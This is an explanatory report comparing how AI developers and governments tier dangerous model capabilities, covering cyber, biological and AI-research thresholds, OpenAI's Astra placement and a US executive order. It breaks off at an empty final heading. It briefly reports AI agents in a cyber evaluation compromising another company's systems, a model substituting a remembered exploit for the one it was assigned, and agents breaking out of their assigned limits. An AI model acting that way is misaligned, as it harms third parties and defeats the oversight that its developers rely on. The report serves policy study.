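# Shared sensitivity tiers for AI capabilities across developers and governments

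## What a capability tier is, and what sharing one would mean

Companies that build the most advanced AI models sort them by how dangerous their abilities are, and some governments have begun to do the same. These classifications cover a few fields in which a capable model could help someone do great harm, chiefly cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The main companies also include the automation of AI research. Each company wrote its own scale, so a level on one has no fixed counterpart on another, and sometimes none at all.

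Cyber is the clearest case. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, placed a model called Astra at Critical, the higher of two cyber levels in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Critical means, roughly, that with the right tools and access the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If Anthropic, a rival developer, trained a model that could do the same, its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, would have no cyber level for it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the published policies and found that Anthropic had left its cyber threshold undecided in version 2.2 and dropped the category in version 3.0, of February 2026. Anthropic still tests for cyber abilities, but no test result commits it to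 add safeguards under the policy.

As far as the public record shows, later revisions have not added a cyber threshold to Anthropic's main policy. Anthropic's change log mentions none up to version 3.3, of May 2026, and the threshold changes listed in its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, concern AI research and biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic does cover cyber offence in a separate framework on catastrophic risk, which California law requires large developers to publish. Both companies therefore track cyber risk, but only OpenAI has a level for it in its main policy. That level may change, since OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

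The scales differ because they were developed separately. In 2023 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea of a *safety framework*, a published policy in which a developer sets danger thresholds and states what it will do when a model crosses one. Anthropic piloted the first such policy that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) were modelled on the biosafety levels that grade laboratories by the germs they handle. In the early scheme, ASL-2 covered the models of the day and ASL-3 covered models with more dangerous abilities, such as helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to the entry *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* in AGORA, a database of AI rules. Other developers followed with their own levels. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*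 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year.

### Thresholds, tiers and what hangs on them

A *capability tier* is a named level assigned to a model based on what it can do in a dangerous field, with consequences attached to the level. A *threshold* is the test or description that separates one tier from the next, so two thresholds make three tiers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from the British nuclear industry. A yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those thresholds, operators must keep the risk as low as is reasonably practicable.

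Thresholds are supposed to be set before a model is trained. A company that has already paid for training has strong reasons to find the resulting risk acceptable, and Koessler and colleagues count protection against this motivated reasoning among the main benefits of fixing a threshold in advance. They add that the threshold also gives the company a reason to produce a low risk estimate. Testers also have to be able to apply the threshold. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, has a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but a tester can't determine from the name of a risk when a model has crossed a threshold.

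The tiers are meant to track *sensitivity*, which is how much harm could follow if the wrong people could use a capability or learn how it works. The definition includes learning because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network may help an attacker who never uses the model.

Developers mostly use tiers to decide which safeguards they must apply. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. The developers did not have to show that the models were dangerous. Tiers can also differ in how much they prescribe, and *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes two designs. In one, a regulator mandates a fixed list of safeguards for each tier, regardless of cost. In the other, the developer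 chooses safeguards from a menu, as long as they reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Two developers could therefore agree on a model's tier but disagree about which safeguards to apply.

A tier can also govern who may use a model. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans for its ASL-3 safeguards that included tiered access. The company would vet partners for trustworthiness and for the benefit of their intended use, and would adjust its standard safeguards for those who passed.

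Finally, a tier can determine who may be told what the model can do. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic promised to publish key information about its evaluations but held back sensitive details, and its August 2026 risk report has a section on the scope of redaction. Access to this information can be separate from access to the model. A bank's security team might be allowed to run a model but not to read its full test results, while a regulator might read every result without ever running the model. Any proposal to share tiers therefore has to specify which consequences the parties would share, because two governments might well agree on safeguards and still be unable to show each other the evidence.

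### Capability tiers, risk tiers and compute thresholds

A capability tier records what a model can do. A *risk tier*, as Caputo and colleagues use the term, is a band of expected harm, and to place a model in one an assessor must also ask who would misuse it, how skilled they are, what defences they face and how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues write the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as

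*expected harm = N × P × h*

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm per success. The harm that AI adds is the figure with the model minus the figure without it. They then multiply by a number for the *release condition*, the way in which the developer makes the model available. A public service counts as 1. Access for vetted users only counts as less than 1. Open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download, run and alter, can count as more than 1, because users can copy the model and strip out its safety layers.

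A model's risk tier can depend on how it is released, even when its capability tier stays the same. In an invented example, before a very capable model is released, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on company networks, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million, for a total of $100 million. Offering the model as a public service raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%. The total becomes $300 million, so the model adds $200 million in harm a year. If releasing it only to vetted defenders multiplies that added harm by 0.05, the result is $10 million. If releasing open weights multiplies it by 3, the result is $600 million. The model is in the top capability tier in all three cases, but if the line between a lower and a higher risk tier is $100 million, the vetted release falls in the lower tier and the other two fall in the higher one.

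The multiplier largely determines the result here, but it also has the least evidence behind it. Anterola and colleagues treat their values as illustrative guesses and say their evidence is weakest on how much each release condition changes exposure.

A model's risk tier can also change while the model stays the same. Caputo and colleagues mention that this can happen when a group of attackers gains new skills or when someone finds a new jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Risk presumably varies by country too. Two countries could run identical tests on a model and still expect different amounts of harm from it, because only one has patched its hospitals' computers. No single party has all the information needed to assign a risk tier, since a developer knows its model but a government is better placed to know what hostile groups can do. Capability tiers are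 therefore easier to share than risk tiers, but they leave out much of what makes a model dangerous in practice.

Developers have mostly chosen capability too, because risk is harder to measure. American aviation rules can require that catastrophic failures stay below one in a billion per flight-hour because engineers have long records of how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that AI has no such history and calls capability thresholds an effective compromise. Koessler and colleagues propose that companies first decide how much risk is tolerable, then work out which capabilities would exceed that level, and act on tests of those capabilities. They also think that companies have focused on whether a capability could cause a disaster and given too little weight to how likely that is, which can make thresholds needlessly strict.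 Caputo and colleagues worry that thresholds may be too lax, since a test shows only the least that a model can do.

Existing scales use both approaches. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to expected harm, while OpenAI's levels describe abilities, so a model can reach High, the lower of OpenAI's levels, without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

A *compute threshold*, a limit on the amount of calculation used in training, is simpler than either. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations and classes general-purpose models above it as posing systemic risk. Anyone with the training records can check how much compute a model used, and the developer can forecast it before training begins. But a model's size doesn't reliably indicate whether it has dangerous abilities, so Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter to pick out models worth testing.

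### Who puts a model in a tier

A *classifying authority* is a person or body whose decision to put a thing in a tier binds others. The official who marks a document secret is one, because everybody who handles the document afterwards has to respect the marking. In *self-classification*, the maker assigns the tier. OpenAI did this when it placed Astra at Critical, under a rule it had also written. It was not acting as a classifying authority, because no rival or government has to treat Astra as Critical.

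Most of the published argument about authority concerns who should write the rule. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate choice. Caputo and colleagues report on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. They grant that developers have the most technical expertise but hold that the public and its governments should decide how much risk society accepts. They add that commercial pressure to cut corners will be greatest around the most capable systems. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, go further, arguing that AI companies and safety organisations have already taken over life-or-death decisions and subverted democratic processes in doing so.

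These are good reasons for a public body to set the thresholds, but they do not by themselves show that the same body must assign each model to a tier. A government could set the thresholds, a licensed laboratory could run the tests and the developer could assign the tier, subject to audit. Whether that would be enough depends on how much room for judgement the thresholds leave.

### Four ways of sharing a scale

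The least demanding arrangement is an *equivalence table*, an agreed list of which levels on one scale count as which levels on another. Existing scales and tests stay the same. The comparison by Anterola and colleagues suggests that a table for cyber would match OpenAI's High level with Google DeepMind's single level, leave OpenAI's Critical level without an equivalent, and have nothing in Anthropic's column. Such a table would show the mismatch over Astra but not fix it. A related proposal from Anthropic, for a common scale of jailbreak severity, is similarly modest. It aims to let developers and governments describe the same problem in consistent terms.

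Under a *common minimum*, every party must act by the time a model reaches an agreed threshold, and any party may act earlier. Anthropic could keep its own names and levels, but it could no longer have a model past the agreed cyber threshold without a duty attached. Anterola and colleagues rightly pair the minimum with a shared measurement procedure, because without one, each developer could design a test that keeps its own model below the threshold.

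*Mutual recognition* requires more trust, because one body accepts another's classification without a new assessment. If a British institute put a model in a tier, an American agency would act on that finding and skip its own tests. This saves time, and the developer doesn't have to hand over its model twice. But the agency takes on the institute's mistakes, and developers have a reason to go first to the most lenient assessor.

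The most demanding way to share tiers is for everyone to use the same scale and for a single authority to place every model on it. No one would have to translate between scales, and the authority would settle disputes. But developers and governments would have to give up the final say on how to classify models they built or have to defend against, and any error by the authority would affect everyone at once.

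There are five views on who should set a common scale, and they differ on whether different assessors would put the same model in the same tier and whether sharing needs a classifying authority at all. The first is that a government should decide. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed something close to this. He wants mandatory testing and regulators with the power to block a release, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The second is that developers should decide together. They could draw on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which has a table of capability thresholds that the company recommends to the whole industry. The third, held by Anterola and colleagues, is to keep separate schemes above a common minimum. The fourth is that governments should agree on tiers among themselves. OpenAI's call for international standards with shared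 definitions and agreed baselines, reported in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, points towards this. The fifth is that developers and governments should wait until the measurements are better. Caputo and colleagues accept that the science is immature but would start now with imperfect tiers, partly because trying would show where the measurements fall short.

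## How the developers' tiers compare

Whoever sets a common scale would have to replace or connect thresholds that developers already use. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from April of that year, is the oldest text that any of the three main developers still applies. OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks as recently as May, when it published a separate document on its legal duties. OpenAI applied the version 2 wording to Astra in September, although it was already working on the rewrite that Constantin reported.

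Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026. Its main thresholds are called critical capability levels, and version 3.1 adds a lower kind, the tracked capability level, for risks that are significant but not severe. The cyber threshold has the same wording as in version 3.0, which Anterola and colleagues used for their comparison.

Anthropic's 2026 revisions superseded the version 2.2 wording on weapons, which METR quoted in December 2025, but the old wording still shows how the company defined its levels. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together.

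| Field | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems with no human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Critical level: helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | No threshold in the main policy |
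| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in making known threats, compared with 2021 tools | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without people | Tracked level: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm. Critical level: helps the same actors enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Superseded wording (2.2). CBRN-3: significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain weapons and use them. CBRN-4: substantially helps moderately resourced state programmes |
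| Automated AI research | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | Acceleration level: has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Automation level: can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Thresholds exist, revised in 2026 |

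### Levels that do not line up

The word "critical" means different things in these policies. Google DeepMind's critical cyber level corresponds roughly to OpenAI's High, so a Google model reaching its critical level would be less alarming than an OpenAI model reaching Critical.

Microsoft has four levels, from low to critical, and sets a different threshold for the top one. In the text that METR quoted, a model is critical if it greatly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known CBRN weapon. OpenAI would put that model at High, since its Critical level requires a dangerous new threat or a production process that runs without people. The two companies are closer on people with some training. Microsoft's high level includes meaningful help to someone with, for instance, a science or engineering education, and OpenAI's High refers to anyone with a basic relevant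 technical background.

Anthropic's old CBRN-3 described nearly the same person as OpenAI's High level, but it required the model to help with using the weapon as well as making or obtaining it. Google DeepMind describes attackers by their resources and doesn't mention their training. A wealthy group with no biologist therefore clearly fits OpenAI's level but may not fit Google DeepMind's, while a virologist working alone on a small budget clearly fits Google DeepMind's but may not fit OpenAI's.

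The companies have also moved in opposite directions on lower levels. OpenAI deleted "low" and "medium" from version 2 because they had played no practical part in its work. A year later, Google DeepMind added its tracked levels. If a model could help someone carry out a chemical attack that causes significant but not severe harm, Google DeepMind would now place it in a named tier and have to assess the remaining risk before release. At OpenAI, the same model could be below High and so have no tier.

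The developers' tiers also cover different fields. Google DeepMind has one set of CBRN levels, while OpenAI sets thresholds only for biological and chemical threats and keeps nuclear and radiological threats in a separate research category. OpenAI's reason is that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Google DeepMind has an exploratory critical level for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and handles it through its usage rules.

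In December 2025, METR counted which elements the twelve published developer policies had in common. All twelve included safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine had capability thresholds, nine covered how often to test, nine had conditions for halting a deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in testing. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had no capability thresholds, and Magic and xAI had thresholds but did not make that testing commitment.

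A count like this can make the policies look more alike than they are. For example, METR correctly listed cyber operations among the threats that Anthropic's version 2.2 covered, but Anthropic had not decided on a threshold for them. The policies agreed most on procedure, but thresholds matter more for a shared scale, and a quarter of the policies had none.

### Ability, added harm and the baseline

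OpenAI's cyber thresholds are based on ability and Google DeepMind's is based on harm, but they overlap because Google DeepMind derives each critical level from the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. Its testers run "early warning evaluations", which measure ability much as OpenAI's evaluations do. They also set alert thresholds, meant to warn the company before a model reaches the critical level. The two approaches differ mainly at the last step, when Google DeepMind has to decide whether the measured ability would add enough harm.

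OpenAI estimates harm at an earlier stage, when it chooses which fields to track and where to set the thresholds. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's frontier AI law sets much lower thresholds for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Two assessors who agreed on what a model could do might still disagree on whether the harm was large enough to count if one used OpenAI's definition and the other California's.

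Several thresholds depend on *uplift*, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Measured uplift depends on the baseline chosen. OpenAI measures biological and chemical uplift against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. For its misuse levels, Google DeepMind measures uplift against a world without generative AI. These baselines are probably close in practice, since generative AI was little used for such work in 2021.

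A baseline that moves with the technology gives very different results from a fixed one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of untrained volunteers could complete a hazardous laboratory procedure with 2021 tools, 20% could do it with a model that anyone can now download, and 22% could do it with a new model. The new model adds 17 percentage points over the 2021 tools but only 2 over the downloadable model. Microsoft's low level has a moving baseline because it includes models that give only publicly available information. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and a model can stop meeting that condition once a rival releases a similar one.

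A fixed baseline helps a shared scale because assessors working in different years compare models with the same thing. But it gets harder to apply over time, because testers need a control group that works without AI, and fewer people now do. It also doesn't measure how much the latest model changes the danger. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both take rivals' models into account later, when they decide which safeguards are proportionate.

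Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI's two cyber thresholds have no stated baseline. OpenAI does apply a baseline when it decides whether to track a field, since the harm must be one that people could not cause with existing tools, such as those of 2021. After that, an assessor can test a model against the cyber thresholds without asking what attackers could already do, which makes these thresholds simpler to apply than the biological ones.

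For AI research, the baseline is each company's own staff. OpenAI's High level refers to OpenAI researchers as they worked in 2024, and Google DeepMind's automation level refers to research teams at Google. The same model could reach the threshold at a company with few engineers but miss it at a company with many, because it could speed up work much more at the smaller one. A model crosses Google DeepMind's acceleration level only after someone has used it and progress has sped up. OpenAI's Critical level includes a similar after-the-fact test, but also a leading indicator, the arrival of a superhuman research agent. Even so, Anterola and colleagues think agreement is closest in this field, because a minimum based on the observed rate of AI progress would already cover the language of all three companies.

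### A simulated network attack under each scheme

Anterola and colleagues use a simulated company network as their public measure of cyber ability. An attack on the network takes 32 steps, and every run starts from the same entry point so that results are comparable.

OpenAI's High level seems to fit best, since it covers end-to-end automated operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. But the threshold doesn't specify how well defended such a target must be, and it doesn't mention simulations. An assessor could also object that the operation was not end to end because the model never had to find its own way into the network. OpenAI leaves such questions to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. The group could reasonably recommend High or ask for more tests.

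The result would not put the model at Critical. That level requires a model to find unknown flaws in many real systems, or to devise new kinds of attack from a general goal, but the model could cross a simulated network with well-known techniques. It might still have the Critical abilities, but this test would miss them.

Google DeepMind would treat the result as a reason to assess the model further. Its assessors would have to estimate how many attackers would use the model, how often they would succeed on real networks, and how much more harm they would do than attackers without generative AI before placing it at the critical level. The simulation provides at most part of the information needed to estimate the success rate. The threshold also does not define severe scale with a number, so two careful teams could make all three estimates and still place the model at different levels.

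Under Anthropic's main policy, the model would have no cyber tier, however well it did on the test. xAI, by contrast, relies heavily on numerical benchmark scores, according to METR. Such a rule leaves almost no room for judgement if the policy names that test, but it can't place the model in a tier if the policy names a different one.

### Where OpenAI placed Astra

Astra is a real case with much stronger evidence. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It confirmed the placement on 1 September, after more testing.

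In one of the tests, ExploitBench, the model has to turn each of 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be inflated because the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used another published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

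The expert tests come closer to the wording of the threshold. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI brought in an outside company, Irregular, for further tests.

This is good evidence that Astra can attack well-defended software without step-by-step guidance. But the threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", and the examples OpenAI described in detail concern a browser engine, a browser and an operating system. Concluding from these examples that Astra meets the "many" requirement takes judgement, which the framework allows. A more cautious assessor might have placed Astra at Critical in early August, while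 someone reading the threshold more strictly might have wanted examples from more systems first.

Google DeepMind's scheme has a single critical cyber level, so Astra could rank no higher than a weaker model that had just reached it. OpenAI's scale has no tier left above Astra either, because version 2 stops at Critical. That could matter under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted by METR, which requires signatories to define, for each systemic risk, at least one tier that their model has not yet reached. OpenAI's separate governance document may deal with this, but under the company's main policy, Astra and a successor far more dangerous in cyber would now be in the same tier.

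OpenAI's biological placement rests on more numerical evidence, though the numbers also depend on choices about scoring. For High, the company uses four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, each with a passing score based on human experts. Astra passed three. One of these was a set of 60 multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge, where Astra answered 63% correctly, below the passing score of 80%. OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that declines a question may know the answer, and this raised Astra's score to 90%. Without the adjustment, Astra would have passed only two of the four tests.

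OpenAI also thinks two of the tests Astra passed may be saturated, meaning that recent models all score too well for the tests to distinguish between them. It therefore treats Astra as High as a precaution and acknowledges that studies with people in real laboratories might change the result.

OpenAI uses four tests of biological design for its Critical tier, and Astra fell short on all of them. In one, the model had to predict which mutations would appear as a bacterial virus evolved, and in another, how single changes to a human protein would affect its function. The tests are stand-ins for designing a dangerous pathogen, and OpenAI chose them partly because they are safer to run. It describes the passing scores as preliminary and consulted 14 outside experts on three of them. Another developer could adopt OpenAI's threshold word for word, choose different stand-ins, and get a different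 result. OpenAI placed Astra below High in AI research.

### What a tier triggers

Matching levels may carry different duties. At High in cyber, OpenAI must protect the model's weights and guard against misuse before an external release. It must also guard against the model acting harmfully on its own before large-scale internal use. At its critical cyber level, Google DeepMind calls for protection of the weights and, before an external release, a *safety case*, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It doesn't require this safety case for misuse before internal use or further development. Google DeepMind deals with internal dangers under a separate tracked level, for models that could get around basic oversight.

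The difference matters in practice. In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, agents running one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations compromised another company's systems. A government reading a table that equated OpenAI's High with Google DeepMind's critical level would learn how capable the two models were, but not that reaching the cyber level leads to checks on internal use at only one of the companies.

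OpenAI's Critical level has the harshest consequence on paper. Under version 2, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In 2025 it had no such standard and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting the framework two weeks before it designated Astra. OpenAI had paused only some training, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and held back certain larger runs until 28 August while it tightened isolation and monitoring. It then judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release, and released the model on 3 September. Outsiders can hardly check whether this satisfied the rule, since OpenAI also decides what the Critical standard is.

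Security against theft is the only area where a developer's framework uses a scale from outside the companies. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, defines five security levels for model weights, which rise with the strength of the attacker that a developer should be able to keep out. Google DeepMind attaches these levels to its thresholds. It recommends level 3 for a model that accelerates AI research and level 4 for one that automates it. For cyber, CBRN and manipulation, it recommends "2+", which is RAND's level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

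Google DeepMind altered the scale it borrowed from RAND by adding a level 2+. It follows RAND's goals for each level but leaves out the list of concrete measures, which RAND offered only as information, so two developers could both claim level 3 and protect their models in different ways. Still, a reader can see from the levels that Google DeepMind considers theft of a model that automates AI research more dangerous than theft of one that helps with cyberattacks. OpenAI's table doesn't allow that comparison because it applies the company's own High security standard to all three fields.

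### Access for vetted users

Developers also use tiers to decide who gets the strongest version of a model. When OpenAI announced Astra's placement, it limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and said defenders would get wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It did not say in the announcement who qualifies. The cyber results OpenAI published with the announcement are for Astra with Daybreak Blue access, which is more capable than the version ordinary users get. To compare those results with another company's, readers need to know which version each company tested.

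Google DeepMind can let a few trusted testers use a model before assessing it against the company's thresholds, provided an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable. In OpenAI's framework, user vetting comes after the capability assessment. A company that restricts a model to trustworthy users can cite the restriction as one of the safeguards that make release acceptable, for both biology and cyber.

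In biology, at least one outside organisation has been given more access than the public. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested versions of Astra before release, including one trained not to refuse. This access was for evaluation, unlike a programme that would let a vaccine laboratory use such a model in its daily work.

In all of these arrangements, each developer decides whom to trust. A hospital security team that has passed OpenAI's checks still has to apply separately to Google DeepMind or Anthropic, under different rules. An attacker who fails one company's checks can try another, unless the companies tell each other whom they have turned away. With shared capability tiers, the companies would agree on which models need restricted access, but they would still need common entry rules before one could rely on another's vetting.

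## The case for a government deciding the tier

So far, the company that built a model has also decided its tier. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical and then judged that its own safeguards were good enough for release. That judgement may have been right, but under OpenAI's framework, nobody outside the company had a say in it. A developer that holds a model back risks losing customers to rivals, so it has a reason to interpret its own thresholds leniently, even if it set them before training.

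Governments are also better placed to know who might misuse a model, and intelligence agencies keep most of what they know about hostile groups secret. Suppose a model becomes able to break into one make of industrial controller. Its developer would see a better test score, but an intelligence agency might know that a foreign military unit has spent two years trying to get into that controller and that several hundred water plants use it. OpenAI leaves nuclear weapons out of its tiers for a similar reason.

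A law can also cover companies that would never voluntarily adopt a shared scale. Some developers' policies have no capability thresholds, and a new company may have no policy at all. A government can apply one threshold to every developer in its jurisdiction, though not to those abroad.

Even critics of American policy accept much of this case. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) grants that a security review before release is reasonable in principle, since governments have long reviewed other technologies with both civilian and military uses. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, proposes that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict a model. Both object mainly to how the administration has used its power.

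### Amodei's power to block a release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei argued for a blocking power. He wrote that he hadn't asked for one earlier because in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Detailed rules might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, so Anthropic instead supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and tests. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities, changed the situation by showing that models could already disrupt banks and infrastructure. He believes biological risks may soon follow.

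He compares his proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety in the United States. A qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three risks. If the tests indicated unacceptable risk, the government could block the release. A public agency could do the testing, or the government could authorise and inspect private organisations to do it.

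Under this arrangement, compute determines which models need testing, the assessor measures what they can do, and the government decides whether the result is acceptable. Amodei also wants to limit the government's power to the four named risks, and wants the law to include protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A published standard, written reasons and a right of appeal are obvious candidates for these protections.

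He concedes that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs. Independent testing would help inform them, but the government would still have to decide how much risk is too much. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted a different complaint, that Anthropic was proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. This complaint has some merit, because a rich company can more easily afford the tests, but the compute threshold would exempt developers that train only small models.

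### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump had signed a more modest measure, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft would have made vetting before release mandatory, and a May draft would have given the government 90 days of access to each model. The signed version made the arrangement voluntary and cut the period to 30 days.

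Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave three officials 60 days to set up the system: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

The government first had to develop a classified process for testing the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. It also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no guarantee of seeing its own results. The single threshold creates two tiers, covered and not covered. Both are based only on cyber capabilities, so a model would not be covered for being able to help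 someone make a pathogen.

The NSA Director makes the determination, but must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. None of them has a veto. The wording is ambiguous, because "such a determination" could mean the choice of threshold, the decision about a particular model, or both. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* interprets it as giving the Director control of the designation.

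The officials then had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". The 30 days are counted back from the release to those partners, which may come well before the public release. If a company planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 March and to everyone on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January. The access comes with requirements on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.

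The developer and the government would also choose the trusted partners together, to promote secure innovation and strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order separately directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It has no criteria for who qualifies as a trusted partner.

Section 3(c) of the order bars using these provisions to create a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. But Section 5 leaves the existing legal powers of government departments intact. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company could not sue under it if a review ran past 30 days.

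The order has no procedure for a model that alarms the testers. If reviewers decide on the last day that a model is too dangerous to release, they can try to persuade the developer or use a power under another law. The designation mostly governs who sees the model first, and it doesn't require any particular safeguards.

### One official sets and applies the threshold

According to *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, October 2026), the order lets the NSA Director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the agencies checks the result, so a badly designed test could put many models in the wrong tier without anyone noticing.

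The defence is that someone has to make the final decision, and the NSA Director knows more about cyberattacks than most officials. The Federation accepts this and would leave the decision with the agencies. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. The Federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish criteria for trusted partners.

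The centres would be independent of the companies but less clearly of the government, since they already work for the agencies whose tests they would check. They could still catch technical errors, but they would be a weaker protection against political pressure.

### The unpublished framework

In late July, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear how the review would work, what would count as a frontier model, and whether participation was really voluntary. The White House met its 1 August deadline but didn't answer these questions in public. On 3 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using it.

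The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which matters for any shared scale.

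Outsiders may have lost another source of evidence. De Mooy cites reports that, days after the order, the administration told its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, to stop publishing its assessments.

Later announcements have not filled the gap. On 4 October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to make recommendations. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that it will cover standards for advanced models. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents break out of their assigned limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes these as covering controls and incident response, with no scale for sorting models. The companies'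 White House Accord is also voluntary, and its first milestones, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), concern internal controls and auditors.

### The Fable 5 directive

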